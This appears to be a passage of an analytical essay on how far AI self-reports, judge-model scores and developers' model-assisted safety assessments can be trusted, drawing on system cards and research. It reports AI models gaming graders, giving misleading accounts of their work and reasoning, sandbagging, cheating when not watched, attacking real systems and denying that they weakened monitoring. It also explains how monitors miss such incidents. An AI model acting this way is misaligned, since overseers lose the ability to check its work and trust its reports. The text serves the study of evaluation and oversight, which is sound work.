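But Petruzella also objects to dismissing such statements outright. People accept what chatbots say about history and law, and take their reports of uncertainty seriously, but refuse to consider what they say about feelings, where believing them might create moral obligations. This is a fair criticism of anyone who would ignore the reports whatever the evidence, but it is weaker against someone who trusts a model only on subjects where people have checked it. Chatbots have a track record on dates and stated confidence that people can examine, but they don't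 yet have one on feelings. Petruzella accepts this difference but thinks it is less decisive than it first appears.

### Mythos 5's warnings about its own reports

Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against its internal states. The company had another Claude model interview Mythos 5 about its circumstances, about 40 times on each of 41 questions. In 99% of its responses, Mythos 5 said it couldn't verify whether its introspection had any access to its underlying states, and in 82% it said its opinions about its situation might be a product of training.

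These warnings are weak evidence of insight. The warnings about introspection appeared in 83% to 99% of responses from all six models Anthropic compared. The worry about trained-in opinions rose from about 20% of summarised opinions in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to about 80% in the two Mythos models. Anthropic doesn't believe that any change in its training justifies the increase, or that advanced self-awareness caused it. It suggests that newer training data may contain more discussion of the problem. A model could give the warning by repeating that discussion, even if it had no access to its own states.

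The request for checks is still a good one, and anyone can see why without trusting Mythos 5.

Anthropic compared the model's reports with its internal activity by looking for patterns associated with emotions at the point where the model rated its feelings about its circumstances. Patterns for "refreshed" tended to accompany higher ratings (a correlation of 0.40), and patterns for "exasperated" lower ones (−0.37). This is only modest support for the reports, because the patterns also respond to the wording of the conversation, so an emotional question could affect the pattern and the rating separately. A stronger test would alter the pattern while keeping the wording fixed, then check whether the rating changed.

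The ratings also depended somewhat on the interviewer, differing by 0.85 points on a seven-point scale between interviewers who led the model toward positive answers and those who led it toward negative ones. In three long conversations that Anthropic chose because the model had drifted from its usual character, the model expressed very different views, in one case pleading with the company not to stop running it. Anthropic found that such drift was rare, but it doesn't know which of a model's conflicting opinions should count as the model's own.

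Whether a model's warning about itself deserves more belief than its self-praise depends on how often good and bad models would give each, as in the example of the islanders who call themselves fools. Blandfort and Pawar found that models tend to give flattering accounts of themselves. On tests where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models given only a description of the situation estimated rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Well-behaved models and many badly behaved ones can therefore be expected to say "I would not do that". An admission of a particular fault goes against this tendency, so it is usually stronger evidence, especially if models without the fault rarely make it. The misaligned models' self-ratings were informative in this way because they changed when the models changed.

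A general statement that "my self-reports may be unreliable" has no such advantage when nearly every model produces it nearly every time. Developers could also make specific admissions worthless by rewarding models for sounding modest. Even then, people can sensibly act on a warning without believing it. For example, a programmer warned that a model may have edited the wrong file can open the file and check.

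## Experiments on track records graded by models

A company's staff can't read every answer its chatbot gives customers, so the company may rely on a judge model's score. Like the record in Roxanne's notebook, that score is only as independent of the source as the grader is.

### How a judge's mistakes change a score

Suppose a company's judge accepts 90% of the chatbot's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, the judge accepts 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of its answers. If the chatbot's accuracy then falls to 60%, the judge accepts 58%. Both scores are slightly below the chatbot's true accuracy, but the company will notice the decline.

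Now suppose the judge learned many of the same mistakes as the chatbot and accepts 75% of the wrong answers. When the number of customers getting wrong answers doubles, the score falls only from 87% to 84%, which the company could easily put down to chance.

| Share of wrong answers accepted | Score at 80% accuracy | Score at 60% accuracy | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
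| 10% | 74% | 58% | 9 |
| 75% | 87% | 84% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| 95% | 91% | 92% | 0.95 |

In the last row, the judge accepts wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so the score goes up as the chatbot gets worse.

A company that knows how often its judge errs can correct the score. Write s for the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Then

measured rate = 0.9 × true accuracy + s × (1 − true accuracy),

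and rearranging gives

true accuracy = (measured rate − s) / (0.9 − s).

For the lenient judge and a score of 84%, this gives (0.84 − 0.75) / (0.9 − 0.75) = 60%, which is the correct value. Rogan and Gladen published the general formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to scores from judge models. In practice the company also has to estimate the 0.9.

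The formula fails when s is 0.9, because the judge then accepts 90% of all answers however accurate the chatbot is, and the correction becomes 0 divided by 0. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes this case from its derivation for that reason. Grading more answers wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the judge's 90% acceptance rate.

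### Why the labels have to come from outside

To estimate s, the company needs a set of answers that something other than the judge has identified as wrong. It can then count how many of them the judge accepted. If it used the judge's verdicts to pick out the wrong answers, it would find that the judge accepts none of them and all of the right ones. The formula would then give (0.84 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 84%, the score the company started with.

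Checking only the answers that the judge rejected isn't enough either. In April 2026, Anthropic described using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for deliberate underperformance in 1,000 records of Claude Mythos Preview's work on tests. Researchers read the 20 records, or parts of records, that Sonnet flagged, and classed one as possible deliberate underperformance. Their review shows how often Sonnet raised a false alarm. To estimate how much it missed, someone would have to read a sample of the records it passed.

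The sample also has to contain enough wrong answers. If an employee checks 100 answers from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, only about 20 of them will be wrong. Suppose the strict judge accepted two of the 20. The best estimate of s is 10%, but the true value could plausibly be from 1% to 32%. A score of 74% could then mean an accuracy from 72% to 82%. If the lenient judge accepted 15 of the 20, s could plausibly be from 51% to 91%, and a score of 87% would fit any accuracy from 0% to 92%. The company would do better to ignore the lenient judge and use the employee's own count of 80 right answers in 100.

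The lenient judge does so badly because the formula divides by 0.9 − s. For the strict judge the divisor is 0.8, so an error of one point in the measured score becomes 1.25 points in the corrected one. For the lenient judge it is 0.15, so the same error becomes 6.7 points. In an experiment in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the divisor was about 0.44, which more than doubles such errors. But the formula's average bias there stayed below 0.7 percentage points even when the share of right answers differed between the labelled sample and the test, whereas the paper's own method was off by up to 14 points.

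*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether titles that models recommended were in a given catalogue. The sample was too small for the film catalogue MovieLens, where only three labelled titles came from outside the catalogue and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. Compared with human labels, the judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives. It was wrong about 12% of the labelled titles, but these errors partly cancelled out, so the overall rate shifted by only 4 percentage points.

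Another method, PPI++, starts from the human count and uses the judge only to adjust it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula as

estimate = accuracy in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's acceptance rate on the other answers − its acceptance rate in the sample).

Suppose the employee finds 80% of the sample correct, and the judge accepts 72% of the sample and 74% of the other answers. The sample was probably a little harder than the rest, so with λ set to 1 the estimate rises by the two-point difference, to 82%. Analysts choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are correct, the best λ is zero, and the estimate depends only on the employee's grades.

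People's labels can lose their independence too. In the catalogue study, people entered their labels on a form that displayed the judge's verdict, which may have swayed their labels toward it. Roxanne did something similar when she copied the gauge's reading instead of reading the dipstick. A second set of labels agreed closely with the first, but the comparison was too small to rule out the verdict's influence.

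The model's account of its own work can also mislead a person. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the researcher peralice describes testing Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that gave it a chance to cheat. Automatic graders marked some attempts as cheating, but the model's descriptions of its solutions made it look as if the graders had bugs. Closer inspection showed that the numbers in the code differed slightly from those in the descriptions, but enough to change what the solutions did. Anyone who had relabelled those attempts based on the descriptions would have replaced a fairly independent check with the model's own testimony.

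A correction based on labels for one model may also fail for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing a correction for a new model assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers from both of two models. Model A is unrelated to the judge, is right 80% of the time, and has 10% of its wrong answers accepted. Model B belongs to the judge's own family, is right 60% of the time, and has 75% of its wrong answers accepted. A scores 74% and B scores 84%, so the less accurate model scores higher. Correcting B's score with the error rates measured on A raises it to 92.5%, even further from the true 60%.

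The same can happen to a single model over time. If developers train it on the judge's verdicts, it may learn to write wrong answers that the judge accepts. Suppose its accuracy stays at 60% while s rises from 10% to 40%. Its score rises from 58% to 70%, and a correction that still uses the old s puts its accuracy at 75%. The training appears to have raised accuracy by 15 points, when it only taught the model to get more wrong answers accepted.

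### Judges that favour their own answers

Model B's advantage could come from favouritism if the judge is more lenient toward answers that seem to be its own. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found this kind of bias in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), using models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 to judge summaries of news articles. The models tended to rate their own summaries above those by other models and by people. They could recognise their own summaries better than chance, and when the researchers trained them to do this more accurately, the favouritism grew in proportion to the improvement.

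A model acting as judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) makes this objection to earlier tests in which a model compared its own text with another model's. It also lists other habits that could be confused with favouritism, such as a preference for long answers. A judge that writes long answers and prefers them would appear to favour itself even if it could not recognise its own work.

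*Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with this by using "gold judgments", which stand in for an answer's real quality. Its DBG score is a judge's score for its own answers minus the gold score for those answers. Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average of 8.5 and a rival's 7.5. If the gold scores match, its answers are better. If both gold scores are 7.5, it has overrated its own answers by a point. Where a judge grades answers one at a time, testers also need to know how far it overrates other models' answers, since it may score all answers too high. The measurement will also miss some of the bias if the gold scores come from a source that shares the judge's preferences, because they will be too high for the same answers.

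Anthropic's system cards use a simpler design that needs no measure of quality. As Anthropic explained in May 2026, a Claude model scores records of an AI agent's work from 0 to 10 for safe behaviour. Some of the records include unacceptable actions, such as misleading the user. The grader is told either that Claude or that another developer's model produced the same record, so any difference in score beyond random variation must come from the label. The real author is a small Claude model that isn't among the graders being tested. Anthropic also varies whether the grader is reminded that it is Claude and whether it can reason before it gives a score.

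| Grader | Extra points for work labelled as Claude's | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | A measurable bias, especially after a reminder that it is Claude | Anthropic, April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Less than 0.2 | Anthropic, April 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | A noticeable bias in three of the four versions of the test | Anthropic, April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Up to 0.4 | Anthropic, May 2026 |
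| Claude Opus 4.8 | No measurable bias | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No significant bias | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.1 | Anthropic, September 2026 |

These effects are small. A tenth of a point would change a decision only when a record was very close to the pass mark. But the September result shows that the bias can return in a later model, so finding no bias in one grader doesn't remove the need to test the next.

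The design leaves out two things that matter when Claude models actually grade one another. A grader might recognise the style of its own work without being told who wrote it, which Anthropic deliberately excluded by using a different author. It might also make the same mistakes as the author. For example, the judge that learned the wrong refund period from an outdated web page will accept that period whether the chatbot is labelled "Claude" or as a rival's, so the test will show no favouritism even if the judge accepts 75% of wrong answers.

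Human labels can in principle reveal both problems. The judge in the catalogue study came from the same developer as one of the four models it graded, though it never saw which model had produced a title. Its net error was −4.1 percentage points on that model's titles and −3.9 points on the others', so there was no sign of bias in that model's favour.

### Mistakes that different models share

Using a judge from another developer would solve the refund problem if different developers' models made different mistakes. Goel and colleagues tested this in *Great Models Think Alike* (2025). Two very accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers built a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy. They found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the models' actual ability. Models' mistakes were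 also becoming more alike as the models became more capable.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Some of this overlap was unsurprising, such as the 97% agreement between two Llama models, one of which was based on a close relative of the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that these two models were related, so a company that used one to grade the other would have thought the grader was independent.

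More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. The characteristics the researchers measured, such as accuracy and a shared developer, explained only 34% to 62% of the variation in how much pairs of models agreed on errors. Someone choosing a judge therefore can't tell from its developer and overall accuracy how independent it will be.

An overlap figure doesn't directly give the share of wrong answers a judge will accept. Suppose a chatbot and a judge each answer 100 questions, and each gets 20 wrong. Both are wrong on 10 of them, and on 8 of those they give the same wrong answer. By Kim and colleagues' measure, the overlap is 8 out of 10, or 80%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) would divide by all 30 questions that at least one of them got wrong, which gives 27% (it also uses several answers per question from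 each model). If the judge accepts exactly the answers it would have given, it accepts 8 of the chatbot's 20 wrong answers, so s is 40%.

Later results are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

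The same study reports that 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model, and concludes that the models collectively "know" the answers. That figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because fifteen models guessing at random among four options would produce at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

Ding also used 46 graduate-level science questions to look for errors shared by models from different developers. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models often chose the same wrong option, and they did so consistently. On these questions, GPT-4.1 gave its usual answer in about 85% of samples and the Claude models in about 78%. All four models tested were wrong on six of the 46 questions. The sample was small, and at least one of the comparisons was not statistically significant. Some of the questions may also have been faulty. If the answer key is wrong, good models will all seem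 to make the same mistake, so widespread agreement against a key is a reason for an expert to recheck the question.

If the trend toward shared errors continues, judges will accept a larger share of models' wrong answers as the models improve. This will also be harder to detect, because wrong answers will be rarer. To find 20 wrong answers from a chatbot that is right 98% of the time, an employee has to check about 1,000 answers.

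### Scores settled by events and proofs

Some track records don't depend on a judge's knowledge. When a model forecasts an election, the result shows whether it was right, and no model can have learned the answer in training, because nobody knew it yet. If several models made the same wrong forecast, they would all lose points. People still have to decide whether an event fits the wording of a question, but they rarely need a model's opinion for that.

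AI models now do well by this standard. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. No AI had won this forecasting contest before, which is open to both people and machines. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, they had led by 20 points.

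The comparison between teams is better evidence than the contest result, because a contest with many entrants can have a lucky winner. Both results are better evidence about forecasts of next month's events than about forecasts for 2050. The same methods may work for both, but nobody can yet check the long-range forecasts against what happens.

In mathematics, a proof checked in Lean doesn't need a judge either. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (2026). The Xena Project (2026), which promotes Lean, reported that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check.

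Readers depend on mathematicians to find the mistakes in the remaining 400 or so papers. The three withdrawals reflect only errors that someone had found within a day, so more than 0.4% of the papers may have been wrong.

The manuscripts also don't show how often the model fails. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. OpenAI therefore posted solutions or progress on about 9% of them. To know what the model will do with a new problem, a mathematician needs the results for all 4,000, including any false proofs caught before publication.

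The papers without code may be less sound than those with it. Writing a proof in a form a computer can check exposes gaps in the argument, so if the model tried to write code for every paper, those without it may include proofs with gaps it couldn't fill. They may equally lack code because Lean doesn't yet have the basic definitions for their fields, which wouldn't be evidence that their proofs are unsound.

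### From checked tasks to unchecked ones

People can avoid this problem by choosing at random which tasks to check. The law firm with 10,000 contracts could have its lawyers read a random 200 and compare the risky clauses they find with the model's list. If the model missed nothing in those 200, the firm can be 95% confident that it missed something in fewer than about 1.5% of all the contracts, or 150 of the 10,000. Because every contract had the same chance of being chosen, the firm doesn't have to assume that the 200 resemble the rest. If it relied on the model's score on a published law exam instead, it would have to assume that the exam questions resemble its contracts.

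A random sample supports trust only in the work it was drawn from. The firm needs a new one when it changes the model or takes on a different type of contract. It can't draw a sample for questions that nobody can check, so it must again assume that the model handles them like the ones people can check.

One reason to doubt this is that a model may behave differently when it appears to be taking a test. In one of peralice's test environments, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

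The same post compares Fable 5.2 with Claude Opus 5.5 on a larger set of such tests. Fable cheated in about 10% of attempts and Opus in about 30%, but this gap may overstate the difference in their honesty. Fable also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that wasn't designed as a trap, and peralice's impression was that it overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus does. If so, the benchmark mainly measured how well each model could recognise a trap.

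Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that they recognize when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's report that in 43% of audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, a judge model linked such signs to a choice the audited model made. As cheema points out, the company gives little or no estimate of how these choices would have differed outside a test, so readers can't tell whether to adjust the audit's results, or in which direction.

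The law firm can avoid this problem in its own check by drawing the 200 contracts after the model has finished all 10,000. The model then does the work without any information about which contracts the lawyers will read.

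## How AI developers use models to assess their own models

The law firm's lawyers can read contracts without the model's help. An AI developer preparing a release has far more to review, often in little time, including test software, thousands of test results and millions of records of the model's behaviour. Developers therefore give some of this work to models, sometimes to the model they are testing.

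Anthropic's system cards describe how it uses models to assess its own models. They show where an assessment depends on a model, but rarely how much error this causes, because measuring the error would require repeating part of the assessment without the model and comparing the results. The cards can't show how common the practice is at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, although OpenAI also has models monitor other models' reasoning.

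### Opus 4.6 and the software that tested it

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. This kind of software gives a model tasks, collects its answers and calculates its scores. It might, for example, reject correct answers that end with a full stop. If an engineer asked the model why its score was so low, the model could find the fault and rewrite the scoring rule. The new rule might well be right, but the model would have changed how its own score is calculated.

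The company warned that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers didn't intend, could influence the software that measures its abilities, and that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It thought the risk for Opus 4.6 was not significant because it believed models trained by its standard methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this model.

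The second reason looks circular. If Opus 4.6 had such goals and had tampered with the tests, the tests might have shown no sign of those goals. *nostalgebraist's shortform* had raised a more general form of this worry about the card for the earlier Claude Opus 4, asking "if the model were deceptive and misaligned, wouldn't you have observed the same things". If the results would have been the same either way, they have a likelihood ratio of 1, like the matches in Roxanne's notebook. The blogger, nostalgebraist, strongly doubted that Opus 4 was deceptive, but very little of that doubt came from evidence in the card.

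The circularity is more serious when more of the evidence passed through the model. Anthropic doesn't specify which tests Opus 4.6 worked on, but some of the evidence in the card came from outside the company. The ARC Prize Foundation ran the model on its private puzzles, where it scored 94% on the easier set and 69% on the harder one. The firm Artificial Analysis compared its professional work, such as documents and spreadsheets, with that of other models. If Opus 4.6 had rigged Anthropic's software to make itself look weak, it would also have had to do badly on these tests, whose software other organizations controlled.

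Anthropic also surveyed 16 of its employees. None believed that Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones. The survey mattered because the model had roughly reached the scores above which the automated tests could no longer easily rule this ability out. Anthropic's judgement therefore rested mainly on the survey and on people's impressions of the model's work, neither of which the model could alter by editing test software. But the 16 employees could all have made the same mistake, and a model that concealed its abilities in tests might also conceal them at work.

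So the answer isn't wholly circular. But puzzle scores and staff surveys are evidence about what the model can do, and the company's answer was about the model's goals. Behavioural testing by the UK AI Security Institute and two private organisations, Apollo Research and Andon Labs, is the more relevant outside evidence, and the card reports it separately.

A few days after the release, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* added the argument that Opus 4.6 was unable to undermine the assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. This argument is better because it would hold whatever the model's goals were, and outsiders can test the model's reliability. But it will stop working as models improve. By September, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing a hidden side task without detection.

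Both answers leave out a more ordinary danger, which is that a model can distort a test without any long-term goal, just to get its current task counted as finished. In May, Anthropic described a case in which Claude Opus 4.8 was working under a grader, another language model that read the last 400 kilobytes of the record and prompted it to keep going if tests were failing. Opus 4.8 opened the grader's script, concluded that the grader was wrong, and planned to stop writing the word "failed" and produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the 400 kilobytes. Anthropic classed such behaviour as very rare. But a model that behaved this way could do real damage while debugging its own tests, and a search for hidden goals might not find anything wrong with it. An accidental error in the scoring rule could do the same damage.

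The card for Opus 4.6 does give the size of one scoring error, though nothing suggests that the model's debugging caused it. In March, an improved cheating detector found 11 more questions on a web-search test that copies of the model, working as a team, had answered in unintended ways. Anthropic removed the leaks and reran the questions. The model still got eight of the 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. That error was small, but errors that nobody has found could be larger.

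### Models that review the assessment

Several of Anthropic's 2026 system cards include a section called "Claude's review of this assessment", which reports another Claude model's evaluation of the company's work. Claude Mythos Preview was the reviewer for the cards on Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, and Mythos 5 was the reviewer for the later cards on Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

As Anthropic explained in the Opus 4.8 card, it gave the reviewer a near-final draft of the alignment section. The reviewer could read many of the company's internal Slack channels, where staff had discussed most of the assessment, and could send other AI agents to investigate particular points. Anthropic asked it whether the draft contained material misrepresentations or left out important concerns, and requested a short opinion that the company could publish.

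*Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary on the technology website All Things How, lists the reviewer's reservations about the Opus 4.7 assessment. The system cards themselves contain the later reviews.

| Model assessed | Reviewer | Main reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (April) | Mythos Preview | Time pressure, open questions and thinner evidence from internal use |
| Opus 4.8 (May) | Mythos Preview | No test was designed to detect a model gaming its training; the draft could connect two sets of evidence about the model stopping work early |
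| Mythos 5 (June) | Mythos Preview | The draft left out some problems fixed during development, some commercially sensitive detail and the reasons for some trade-offs |
| Opus 5 (July) | Mythos 5 | The draft didn't cover how the model directs other agents, and understated how often it made confident claims and then retracted them |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Mythos 5 | The draft reported two related observations only in aggregate, and its list of blind spots was incomplete |

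The prompt invited criticism, and the reviewers supplied some that a company might prefer not to print, but all four reviews from May to September reached a favourable overall verdict. This would be expected if the drafts were honest, but also if the reviewer nearly always approves. If it would approve 98% of honest drafts and 80% of seriously misleading ones, for example, its approval would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

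Nobody can work out the real rates from the published reviews, but Anthropic could estimate them by planting errors. It could delete the mention of a known problem from a draft, give the draft to a fresh copy of the reviewer, and repeat this with many problems to see how many omissions the reviewer notices.

Criticism is more useful than approval because readers don't have to trust the reviewer to use it. When Mythos Preview pointed out that no test was aimed at gaming the training process, staff could check this against their list of tests. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this. The reviewer of the Opus 5 card pointed to internal reports that the model could pass on other agents' claims to users without checking them, and staff could look up those reports. Anthropic responded that it planned to study such settings.

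The same review ends with the statement "We made revisions in response to this review", which is part of the text Mythos 5 proposed for publication. Anthropic printed the statement and called the review broadly reasonable, so it presumably stands by the statement. Readers would still need the earlier draft to know what changed.

Even a perfect reviewer could establish only that the draft matched what people inside the company believed. If the staff had misunderstood a test result, the same mistake would appear in both the draft and their Slack messages, and the reviewer would find no discrepancy. The reviews therefore mainly check whether the company is being candid, and only to a much smaller extent whether its assessment is correct.

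In its review of Mythos 5, Mythos Preview mistakenly wrote about "my alignment properties", as if it were the model under assessment. Any reader could catch this error, and Anthropic published the review with a note correcting it. Anthropic also found the review slightly more favorable than the reviewer's own list of possible concerns seemed to justify.

The reviews also risked depending on one another. When the company didn't tell Mythos Preview to avoid its earlier reviews, the model found them and produced a very similar one. A second favourable verdict reached this way adds little evidence to the first. The instruction prevents the copying, but the reviewer and the model under review still come from the same developer. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes this objection to the assessment as a whole. Most of the evaluators belong to one model family, so their agreement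 may reflect shared assumptions. The paper concludes that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant, but it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

### Records that only models have read

The largest jobs Anthropic gives to models are searches through records of what other models did. For Opus 5, Anthropic had Opus 4.8 help summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of training. Claude models then read about 400 of the records in full, and a person examined their noteworthy claims directly.

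This search found evidence against the model. In one record, Opus 5 was solving a puzzle about folding a cube. In its private reasoning, it guessed that the answer was "commonly B" and settled on B. It then told the user that B was the only option that kept the diagonals consistent, though it had never worked this out. A person can confirm a case like this by reading the record, so it hardly matters that a model found it.

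The absence of findings is harder to interpret. Suppose a model did something dangerous in one episode out of 10,000. There would be about 150 cases among the 1.5 million episodes, but a random sample of 400 records would have only a 4% chance of including one. Finding cases outside that sample would depend on whether Opus 4.8's summaries included the details that revealed them.

Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after being told that they had no internet access. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records for such incidents, using an AI agent to speed up the work, and disclosed three in July. In August, staff preparing records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

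The February card for Opus 4.6 therefore reported no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals when a record of this incident existed but had not been read. The incident doesn't refute that statement, because in the company's preliminary view it was no worse than the other three, in which the models pursued only their assigned task. But it shows that "we found no evidence" means little unless readers know how likely the search was to find such evidence if it existed.

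Anthropic then ran a much wider search, first scanning about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records (about 2%) that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding the four again is some evidence that the search works, since it could have missed them, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four 6% of the time, and one that catches 80% would do so 41% of the time. The result makes a very poor search unlikely, but the search could easily be missing one incident in five. The staff also knew what these four looked like when they designed the search. Reading a random sample of the cleared records would help little because such incidents are so rare. Anthropic could learn more by disguising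 a few hundred invented incidents as ordinary records and counting how many Claude flags.

The most serious incident also shows how a model's account of itself can mislead the model checking it. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later tested a new kind of monitor on the record, the monitor missed the incident because it concluded from this reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system when they saw each result from the computer without the preceding record.

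A judge that sees only commands and results can't be swayed by the model's reasoning, but it also misses anything the reasoning would have revealed. The company's separate live monitors, designed to block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in its tests.

In July, the company had suggested that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. To test the explanation, it edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real and ran Mythos 5 again from that point. If the stated belief had caused the attack, the clearer evidence should have made an attack less likely, but Mythos 5's behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In October 2026, OpenAI also reported that one of its agents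 had falsely denied weakening its safety monitoring.

A model can also miss problems because it is weaker than the model it is helping to prepare. Anthropic had used older models to check its computer-use training tasks for loopholes. During Mythos 5.1's training, people reading the records noticed that some tasks rewarded the model for guessing passwords. A full audit then found that about half of the computer-use tasks either rewarded cheating or left an easy way to cheat. The older models couldn't find some of the tricks that a stronger model could. Anthropic reports that the weaker models find more when they are given more computing time and better instructions.

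### Training until the tests pass

A developer chooses when to stop training, so if a model fails a safety test, the developer can train it further, test it again, and put off writing the system card until the model passes. A pass reached this way was guaranteed from the start, so readers seem to learn no more from it than Titelbaum's King learned from the jester. In the same post about Opus 4, nostalgebraist doubted that passing the company's tests was still evidence of alignment.

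If a developer keeps training models until one passes a test, whether that pass is evidence of good behavior depends on what the developer does after each failure. Suppose a well-behaved model always passes and a badly behaved one passes 20% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises the probability that the model is well behaved from 50% to 83%. If the developer discards each model that fails and trains a new one without using anything learned from the test, the ratio is still 5, because a badly behaved model remains five times less likely to pass.

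A developer whose methods produce only badly behaved models would still have an 89% chance of getting at least one pass in ten attempts. Nine failures before a pass are a strong hint that the methods are poor, so readers need to know about the failures to revise their starting odds that the model is well behaved.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence if the developer has used the failures to train the same model. The model may have learned to behave well, or only to recognize the test. If badly behaved models now pass 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.1, and someone who started at even odds should be only 53% confident that a model that passes is well behaved.

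Anthropic's main reply is that it keeps its tests separate from its training. According to the Opus 4.8 card, none of the tests in the alignment assessment use the same tools, prompts or detailed scenarios as training, except in the review of training itself, and many cover behaviour that training doesn't directly target. To pass them, a model has to apply what it learned to new situations. This answers the simplest form of the objection. But Anthropic also tests models throughout training, so its staff can see which changes improve the results and can end up favouring those changes without training on the tests.

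The cards also report failures, whereas a company that trained its model until it passed every test would have none to report. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 even though it did slightly worse than Opus 5 on the overall measure of misaligned behaviour. In one set of tasks, the model had no password for a login screen and tried to guess one every time. Such failures make the passes in the same card more believable, because the tests can evidently produce results unfavourable to the company.

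The incidents will make this separation harder to maintain. Anthropic has built tests that recreate parts of them. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found, on a test kept out of training, that more alignment training reduces the biased reasoning behind the incidents. If it now trains future models on close copies of the incidents, passing the recreated versions will be much weaker evidence of good behavior. Even in the current recreation, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that it was a simulation.

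### What outside testers add

Outside testers can avoid the circularity at several points by writing their own tests, running their own software and choosing which records to read. They have found things that Anthropic's own assessments missed. While testing Claude Fable 5.1, one partner noticed that the model had used a flaw in the test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach, in one of thousands of attempts. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same test. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity because the model hid nothing and changed nothing outside the test.

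In the same card, the company acknowledges that external evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught this case and the cybersecurity incidents. In a separate account of those incidents, the company describes finding them in a scan of records. By either account, the tests before release gave no warning.

Outsiders can also confirm an internal result. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 continues misbehaviour more readily than earlier models when testers insert text in which it appears to have already begun misbehaving. Because both groups found the same weakness, a fault in one group's software is less likely to explain it.

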